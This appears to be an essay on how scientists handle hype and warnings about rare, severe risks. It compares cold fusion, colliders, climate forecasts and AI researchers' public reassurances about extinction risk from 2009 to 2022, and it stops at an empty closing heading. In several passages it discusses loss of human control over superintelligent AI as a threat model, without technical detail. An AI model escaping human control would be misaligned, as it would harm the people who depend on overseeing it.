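# Debunking hype and warning of rare disasters: how scientists communicate AI risk, compared with earlier scares

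## Correcting exaggeration and warning of rare disasters

Scientists who talk to the public about a hazard should correct claims that go beyond the evidence and warn of harm that the evidence supports. One sentence can usually do both. The two duties conflict when a disaster would be severe but is unlikely, because a truthful warning sounds exaggerated at the time and usually looks exaggerated afterwards. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have faced this problem in public since about 2009. Biologists, epidemiologists, seismologists and astronomers have faced it too.

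An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% may be asked to comment on a newspaper report that it is coming. If she says that the report is wrong and the disaster will very probably not happen, she is right, but many readers will conclude that they can stop worrying. If she says that the danger is real and somebody should act on it, she is also right, but her comment may well appear under a headline announcing that a scientist has confirmed the story. In one short quotation, she has to choose between correcting the newspaper's exaggeration and keeping readers from dismissing the risk.

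The 5% figure is plausible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every one, even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards.

A *tail risk* is a severe outcome to which the speaker assigns a low but not negligible probability. *Hype* is a claim about a technology or a danger that goes beyond the evidence, whether it overstates benefits or harms. The expert's position is awkward because the newspaper's story is hype about a tail risk.

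### From skepticism to debunking

The best-known account of why scientists feel bound to correct one another comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) described four norms that scientists hold each other to. Scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, treat findings as common property, and work under arrangements that reward disinterested conduct. They should also practise "organized skepticism", which means suspending judgment and testing beliefs against evidence and logic, whoever holds them. Merton called this "both a methodological and an institutional mandate", so on this view a scientist who lets a weak claim pass has failed at part of the job.

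Merton was mostly describing scrutiny among colleagues, and the norm does not oblige scientists to correct claims in public. The reason for doing so appears elsewhere in the essay, where Merton explains that fraud is rare in science because experts check each other's results. Merton observed that to laypeople, who cannot check them, a totalitarian government's pronouncements on race stand on the same footing as a press report about the expanding universe, and the myth may even seem more plausible because it is closer to common sense. If so, only experts can test a bad claim once it reaches the press. This reasoning leads easily to the *debunking norm*, the expectation among scientists that they should publicly correct exaggerated claims and public overreaction. Merton did not draw that conclusion, but AI researchers acted in the spirit of this norm when they reassured the public between 2009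 and 2022.

Scientists seem to put correction first. Dudo and Besley (2016), in *Scientists' Prioritization of Communication Objectives for Public Engagement*, asked scientists to rate five aims of public communication. According to *Investigating mediated public engagement with science on the "science" subreddit*, 390 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science responded. They rated defending science from misinformation highest, followed by informing the public, exciting it, building trust and tailoring messages to the audience. The survey records what scientists say they value, and misinformation can include false comfort as well as false alarm. Still, the ranking fits a habit, discussed in *Scientists' deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions*, of talking down to the public as people who lack knowledge. A scientist who sees the audience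 that way is likely to see calming it as teaching. Merton's norms have fared less well as a description of daily practice, and critics have attacked them on that ground since the 1970s, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Merton Redux*.

The duty to debunk is useful, and the cold fusion affair shows how quickly debunking can work. On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, using palladium electrodes and heavy water. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and most failed. Five weeks later, on 1 May, critics from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) presented their objections to the American Physical Society. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist, judged that this session ended the matter for practical purposes. Investors and governments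 learned quickly, and at little cost, not to count on the discovery.

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, describe the same episode as a failure. They complain that the critics reached their verdict too fast and never weighed the harm of shutting out a source of cheap, clean energy if that verdict was wrong. Some of them work in the field that grew out of cold fusion, and they say openly that their history is partisan. But their complaint does not depend on the physics, because a debunker can be right about the probabilities and still have ignored the consequences of being wrong.

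### What a 5% risk justifies

The price can go into the calculation directly. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, and the precaution costs C for certain. So the precaution pays when pL is greater than C, that is, when

p > C/L.

With C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1%, and a 5% risk is well above it. Across twenty separate risks of this size, a government that always takes the precaution spends 20, while one that never does loses 100 on average. Yet in nineteen of the twenty cases, no disaster would have happened anyway. Those nineteen warnings would be *false alarms*, meaning warnings followed by no disaster, even though each was justified when the experts gave it. The twentieth case is worse for the experts' reputation, because the precaution prevents the disaster and that warning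 looks mistaken too. Successful precautions make the danger look as if it had never been real, an effect known as the *preparedness paradox*.

The formula is crude. If the precaution prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2%. C has to include the benefits people give up, which may be the most disputed quantity for a new technology. It should also include any damage that false alarms do to later warnings, which experimenters have tried to measure.

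Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was answering commentators who had dismissed *existential risk* from AI, the risk of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. NASA officials scoffed, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk nearer 1 in 100, at which a crew would still return safely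 99 times out of 100 after a manager dismissed the warning.

An obvious difficulty with the principle is that C/L shrinks towards zero as L grows, so anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe can demand any precaution. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price concedes that the worry is reasonable but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply works for a 5% risk, but it does not help with a risk of one in a billion, where much depends on how far the figure should be trusted.

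The same arithmetic applies to reputations. A person who meets every alarm with *reassurance*, a public statement that a feared outcome is unlikely or need not concern people, will nearly always be right. But that record may be only weak evidence that the risks were negligible. Suppose there have been twenty independent alarms, and that either each had a 5% chance of coming true or each had a 0.1% chance. The probability that none comes true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, under the 5% hypothesis and 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98, under the 0.1% hypothesis, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.37. Someone who began by finding the two hypotheses equally credible should therefore still give the 5% hypothesis a probability of about 27% after twenty false alarms. Averaged over both hypotheses, the next alarm has a 1.4% chance of being real, which is above the 1% threshold. It would take thirty false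 alarms in a row to bring that chance below 1%. A single disaster, by contrast, multiplies the odds in favour of the 5% hypothesis by fifty.

So a debunker's clean record is weak evidence against people who gave each disaster a 5% chance. It is overwhelming evidence against people who said each disaster was as likely as not, because the probability of avoiding all twenty would then have been about one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the alarms are independent and of one kind. Twenty years without a disaster from a single technology may be much weaker evidence than twenty separate trials, and a good record on food scares is weak evidence of good judgment about earthquakes.

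### How much evidence a claim needs

The threshold C/L is a rule about when to act, and philosophers of science have made a similar argument about what scientists should be willing to assert. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses although evidence never completely verifies one. Someone must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether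 they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

*Inductive risk* is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method and decide what counts as data. Her example is a study of rats dosed with dioxin, published by Dow Chemical toxicologists in 1978, that regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists have read the same slides of female rat livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each reading produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and decided by majority vote.

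A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will raise few false alarms about dioxin, but will miss some real tumours and make the chemical look safer than it is. Calling them all cancerous will burden industry with rules it may not need. Hiding which dose each rat had received would not have solved the problem, because the livers at the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. Maine relaxed its standard after the 1990 reading.

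The dioxin study also shows how people can take more reassurance from a negative result than it supports. Each dose group had 50 rats. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, the expected number of extra cancers in the group would be 0.5, which the test could not have detected. A report of "no observed effect" would be accurate, but it would not show that the dose had no effect.

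Douglas adds that scientists cannot leave the consequences to others, because people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and act on it. This applies to debunking as much as to warning. Scientists who tell the public that nothing will happen are accepting a hypothesis, and with rare disasters the more harmful mistake is a *missed warning*, a disaster that experts failed to warn of or had played down.

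Critics have long replied that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can state its probability and let other people decide, as the expert with the 5% estimate would like to do. Rudner anticipated this and answered that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His answer seems too quick, because someone who says "5%" still has to judge the evidence but leaves the weighing of C against L to others. The critics' reply does have a practical weakness, though, because the journalist wants to know whether the event will happen, and a bare number easily becomes a yes or a no by the time it reaches the reader.

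Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) raise a harder objection in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that science's internal standards are enough to determine when there is sufficient evidence. In their account, scientists use a significance test only to decide whether to accept a result as data, and they accept a theory after corroborating it in several different ways. They argue that letting social values set the standard of evidence would encourage wishful thinking and make disputes harder to resolve, because people can agree on evidence more easily than on values. They would separate judging the evidence from deciding how to act on it.

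Most of this is compatible with warning of tail risks. High stakes are no reason for an expert to raise a 5% estimate to 50%, but they do affect whether a 5% risk deserves a warning. Price goes further and says that the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who would dismiss a catastrophic risk. He doubts that the more dismissive experts have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

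### When the stated probability is tiny

That chance of being mistaken is the subject of a well-known argument in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a safety report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the proposition that the report's argument is sound. What the report supplies is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What the reader wants is P(X), and by the rules of probability

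P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks solid but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, while the case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The total is a little over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the argument rather than a one-in-a-billion accident.

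Retraction rates offer a rough check on the guess that one in a thousand such arguments fails. Ord and colleagues cite a raw rate of about 6 in 100,000 for biomedical papers, and a statistical estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error should be higher. Physics may do better than medicine, as they admit, but it has failures too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

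Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists examined the fear that it might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find their own planet intact, however dangerous the universe is, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. They repaired the argument and put the risk below 1 in a trillion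 per year.

In this episode, experts had indeed overlooked a gap in an important safety case, but the collider looked safer than before once they had filled it. The hardest quantity in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Nobody has a good way to estimate it. Ord and colleagues work through an example for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, then P(X|not A) has to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume such a low value without further argument. A physicist might answer that when a proof of safety contains a mistake, the thing is usually still perfectly safe.

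They consider other objections themselves. One is that doubt about an argument might lower a probability as easily as raise it. This is correct for middling probabilities, such as 5%, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another is that the reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. It does not, because no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, and refusing to drop one is just as likely to cause it. They also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. If it has only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

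The formula is most useful against very confident reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-million chance given a flaw, the result is 10⁻¹², which is 28 orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings gives better grounds for calm without stating a probability. They argue that any black holes would evaporate almost at once; that if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged black holes are harmless; and that if both points failed, dangerous black holes would have destroyed ancient dense stars that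 still exist. Each later argument gives some reassurance even if the one before it fails, which helps the listener more than an even smaller probability would.

### Do scientists understate?

If scientists guard against exaggeration more carefully than against complacency, their forecasts should tend to be too mild. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for that pattern by gathering earlier comparisons between the projections of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and what later happened. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures had mostly followed the projections. The IPCC's first report had overestimated both, but they found few other cases of over-prediction. Two of them also interviewed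 scientists between 2008 and 2011 about the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

From this they proposed that scientists tend towards *erring on the side of least drama*, that is, preferring the less alarming of the estimates their evidence allows. They attribute this to norms that scientists are proud of: restraint, objectivity, skepticism, rationality, dispassion and moderation. Merton's organized skepticism is part of the explanation, since people who doubt every new claim will doubt a dramatic one more. So is statistical convention, which guards more strictly against seeing an effect that is not there than against missing one that is.

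The ozone case shows that a false alarm can harm the people who raise it. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011.

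With the ice sheet, the caution came before the higher estimates. The IPCC did not trust its models of how fast polar ice might begin to flow, so its 2007 report gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 that left out any future acceleration in ice flow, and said so in a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

Brysse and colleagues accept that fear of political attack plays a part in this. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had described a "double ethical bind" between telling the whole truth, with every doubt, and being heard. Opponents quoted his remark about offering "scary scenarios" and left out his hope that scientists could be both honest and effective. But the IPCC draws on scientists from many countries, so American politics cannot explain the behavior of all of them. And a simple fear of error would not push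 estimates in one direction. Brysse and colleagues also point to a dispute in which no industry had a stake. In the 1980s and 1990s, some geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational.

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist writing on the blog RealClimate, called the evidence for the thesis "weak tea". He thought the ice-sheet and ozone cases showed that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate, and that they need to attach better caveats to conditional forecasts. He also named scientists who had readily made dramatic predictions, including some who extrapolated a curve to predict that Arctic sea ice would vanish within years. Their critics, including Schmidt, had objected because the predictions left out the physics, not because they were dramatic. He added that the thesis is hard to refute because reticent scientists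 will not admit to being reticent.

At least one scientist came close to saying so. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers in 2009 that for many of the IPCC's scenarios scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". In the comments under Schmidt's post, a fellow scientist signing as Stefan also defended the thesis. He thought that the dramatic forecasters were exceptions, that colleagues ridicule scientists who take bold positions, and that a document many authors must approve tends towards what they can all accept.

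Schmidt's case against a general bias toward understatement is the stronger one. The comparisons cover only a few quantities, several draw on the same measurements, and temperature, the most closely watched quantity, shows little sign of understatement. The evidence is stronger for a narrower pattern, in which scientists writing a consensus report have no model they trust for the worst outcomes and leave those outcomes out of the headline range. Sea level is the clearest case.

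## AI researchers reassure the public, 2009 to 2022

Between 2009 and 2022, many prominent AI researchers reassured journalists who asked about human extinction, though they usually added that somebody should study the danger anyway. Their answers rested on judgment about where the field was going, because the questions were about a machine that nobody had built. Climate scientists, by contrast, can compare their old forecasts with later measurements.

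### The Asilomar panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and its 25 members included many leading researchers. AAAI asked them to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to separate the myths from the "potential realities". Horvitz told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that computer scientists would have to make some kind of statement sooner or later, because people were growing very concerned about intelligent machines.

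Much of the concern went back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more capable successor, which could do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The result would be a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Later writers, especially Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, popularized the idea under the name "singularity". Kurzweil expected something close to utopia, while others expected people to lose control of the machines.

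In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel thought the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary benefits and problems of AI. Its subgroup on control therefore suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The subgroup also wanted to teach outsiders about AI's promise and turn attention to shorter-term problems.

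Horvitz and Selman did not put a number on the "low" probability or explain the comfort they wanted scientists to share. A reader could not tell whether the panel meant one chance in twenty or one in a billion, which call for very different precautions. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly, and the co-chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. The subgroup was therefore proposing to announce a low probability before the field had defined the event.

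The panel did recommend research that would help if its skepticism proved wrong, especially on ways to understand and verify the range of behaviors of complex systems. It was bolder about the risk that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to build malicious software that learned about its victims and acted in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, yet they favored defensive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Nobody on the panel seems to have proposed telling the public that AI crime was unlikely. Treating the two risks differently may be reasonable, because building a computer virus that learned required only a modest extension of existing tools, while building a superintelligence required ideas that nobody had.

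The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman welcomed the parallel but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had suddenly gained the power to modify genes and had already paused some experiments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which AI researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought that only non-experts felt any urgency.

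At least one member with a central role was less calm. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, had told a newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected that remark and many like it in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, May 2015). Horvitz himself later described the panel differently, listing its finding on superintelligence as "differences" over how concerned to be in a 2016 slide presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. "Overall skepticism" and "differences" can both be fair summaries of one discussion, but they would give the public different impressions.

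The panel had little control over how the press presented its message. The *Times* reported that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralized superintelligences, but ran the story under a headline about scientists' worry that machines might outsmart people. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told the paper that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, particularly about the collection of personal data.

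About five years later, in his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". Its members had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Selman added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of trying. Neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, were responsible for much of this progress, and Selman noted that the field had not predicted it. The panel's members therefore had good reason to call progress slow in 2009, but despite their expertise they did not foresee that it was about to speed up.

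### Mars and the year 2030

Public concern rose again in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, as did Bill Gates in January 2015. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, replied in a 2015 Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be real in hundreds or even thousands of years, but that nobody could work on it productively yet.

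Ng supported this with the example of machine translation. The systems of the time had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated far worse than people. He inferred that humans learn very differently and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He worried more about jobs. Ng had served on Horvitz's committee, but Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference and said he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

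Comparing AI risk to overpopulation on Mars implies that the danger is remote and that early work would be wasted. Early work could be wasted even if the risk is large, because a precaution that prevents nothing is not worth taking. But Mars would fill up visibly over generations, so its inhabitants would have time to respond. People who feared an intelligence explosion thought AI might go from harmless to uncontrollable too quickly for that, and accepting the comparison means assuming they are wrong.

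Ng was also answering a fear that the more careful worriers did not hold. Two of them wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that they feared human extinction as a side effect of what a machine was trying to do, rather than a machine that would "wake up" and want to kill people. They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start early because they thought the research would take several decades.

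Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz took a middle position in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), a short article for computer scientists. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning, but conceded that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work. They still thought that computer scientists must investigate loss of control by any route, even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future".

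Dietterich and Horvitz discounted fears of runaway superintelligence and gave more attention to five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, badly specified instructions, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on wages. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, for example, might drive at 125 miles an hour. They observed that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on this mistake in specifying instructions. They also warned that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being especially intelligent.

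Readers could take this as a call for research or as a dismissal. When an earlier text by the two men appeared, a forum user presented it as "downplaying AI existential risks" and noted that the BBC had covered it. Other readers objected to the headline, and the post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*.

In September 2016 a larger group offered more official reassurance. It was the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Horvitz designed and Stanford University hosts. AI100 appoints a panel every five years or so to assess the field. The first had 17 members, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, and was asked to describe how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The panel wrote in the *Overview* of its report that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". It also "found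 no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", a passage Horvitz quoted in his slides.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted the statement about imminent threats, but in a news report that survives as gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, he objected to the further suggestion that there was no long-term risk. His objection is sound, because a panel that looks fifteen years ahead can reasonably say that no disaster is imminent, but it has not examined whether superhuman machines are possible. The physicist Max Tegmark called the claim that they are impossible controversial and said that some AI researchers found it too pessimistic.

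The panel was also less broad than it seemed. Stone and four of his colleagues had served on the 2009 panel, as had Ng, Dietterich and Horvitz. They were leading researchers and may each have reached the same view independently, but a newspaper reader who saw these statements one after another might have taken them for separate judgments, when to some extent they came from one conversation among colleagues.

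### A poll about dates

One of those four colleagues, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of achievement in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and were then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

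Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5% of the replies fell into that category. The headline of his article in *MIT Technology Review* said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

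The poll had not asked them about that. Russell, one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", protested with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that the same figures could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, and he thought that the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late ones. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

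The gap between timing and risk is easiest to see by splitting the risk in two. Write S for the arrival of superintelligence and X for a catastrophe that it causes. Then

P(X) = P(S) × P(X|S).

Etzioni asked the fellows whether and when superintelligence would arrive (P(S) and its timing), but not how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe if it did (P(X|S)). A fellow who was sure it would come in fifty years, with a 5% chance of killing everyone, would have picked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted her among the unworried. One who expected it in eight years but was sure it would be harmless would have looked like an alarmist.

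The poll also did not record how likely fellows thought each answer was. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years could still have chosen "more than 25 years" as the likelier answer.

Dafoe and Russell cited a survey that, unlike Etzioni's, asked about harm. Bostrom had polled the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That is better evidence about risk than Etzioni's, but "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction, and, as Alexander warned, researchers who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply.

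Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data, which his article had supplied, but he did not explain how an answer about dates could measure danger.

The case for waiting to prepare depends on confidence about when superintelligence will arrive, which the field did not have. If it is a century away and precautions take thirty years, waiting does little harm and later researchers will know more. But according to McAllester, John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. If every year in that range is equally likely, the chance of arrival within thirty years is 25/495, or about 5%. If instead each doubling of the time is equally likely, the chance is about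 39%. An estimate of "maybe hundreds of years" is therefore compatible with a substantial chance that thirty years of preparation would finish too late.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Russell's favorite argument against confident predictions that advanced AI was far off came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which each atom split by a neutron would release more neutrons to split other atoms. Dafoe and Russell concluded that it is better "to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it".

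The Rutherford story is apt in one respect. He knew the existing methods better than almost anyone and was right that they would not yield useful energy, but he was wrong about what somebody else might think of. Ng similarly claimed that human-level AI would need new ideas, which left open how soon those ideas would come. Selman's admission that the field had not foreseen the success of neural networks is a closer parallel, from AI itself.

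The story is weak evidence about probabilities. Russell picked it because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the times eminent scientists dismissed an idea and were right, as physicists did with cold fusion in 1989. The 24 hours between Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's idea are also a little misleading, because Szilard had no material in which the idea would work. He first demonstrated neutron-induced fission in uranium in March 1939, five and a half years later. The episode shows that an expert's claim that something will never happen can be overturned overnight, but also that some time may pass between the idea and the danger, which was part of the skeptics' case.

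### Why they reassured

AI researchers had learned to fear hype because it had cost them funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding shrank. In the late 1980s the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and investors and governments again withdrew funding. Researchers call such periods "AI winters". Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", in a post that Alexander quotes. Promises of utopia and warnings of extinction share the premise that AI will soon be enormously powerful, and a researcher who had seen that premise fail several times might well treat both as the same exaggeration.

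David Krueger, an AI researcher who worries about extinction, thinks this history did lasting damage. After ten years in the field, Krueger (2023) wrote in *Facing ai extinction* that by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their fears science fiction. Krueger found that AI researchers often did not know the arguments themselves. He added that no safe experiment can show for certain whether a system will kill everyone. Scientists, who Merton said value testing, will find it hard to respect a claim that cannot be tested this way.

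Writing from the time supports this. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) opened by noting that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then turned to Etzioni and Ng for researchers' views. Alexander answered with a list of insiders who had expressed concern or expected something drastic, among them Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The claim that only outsiders worried was never accurate. Krueger's explanation accounts for why people dismissed an argument, but it does not show that the argument was good.

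Fear of regulation also played a part, and some researchers said so openly. Grosz and Stone (2018), looking back at the first AI100 report in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, listed among its main messages that misunderstandings of AI could fuel opposition to useful technologies and that poorly informed regulation "would be a tragic mistake". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another member of the panel, praised Etzioni for arguing against "hysteria" about AI, and Brooks (2017) mocked "chicken little" calls to regulate research. Commercial interest does not explain the divide between researchers well. Ng and Horvitz, who offered reassurance, worked for large companies, but DeepMind's founders, who warned of risks, also had a company to protect, and they asked Google for an AI ethics board as a condition of selling it.

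The simplest explanation for these reassurances is that the researchers judged the evidence correctly. In 2009 computers could barely recognize objects, and nobody had a plausible design for a machine with general intelligence. The skeptics were also fairly even-handed. Horvitz and Selman doubted utopia as much as catastrophe, Brooks called a forecast that robots would soon take half of all jobs "ludicrous", and Etzioni rejected both the fearmongering and "the extreme positive hype". This looks more like the debunking norm than salesmanship. Some of them also changed their views as the evidence changed. After language models had transformed the field, *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) called the short-term and long-term implications of AI both critically important.

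The same researchers probably judged the state of the technology well and had bad habits in dealing with outsiders. Their evidence justified saying that a disaster was not close, but not stronger statements such as the AI100 panel's claim of "probably" impossible. The history of disappointment and the dislike of science fiction seem to explain those statements better than the evidence does.

### The same advice in a different tone

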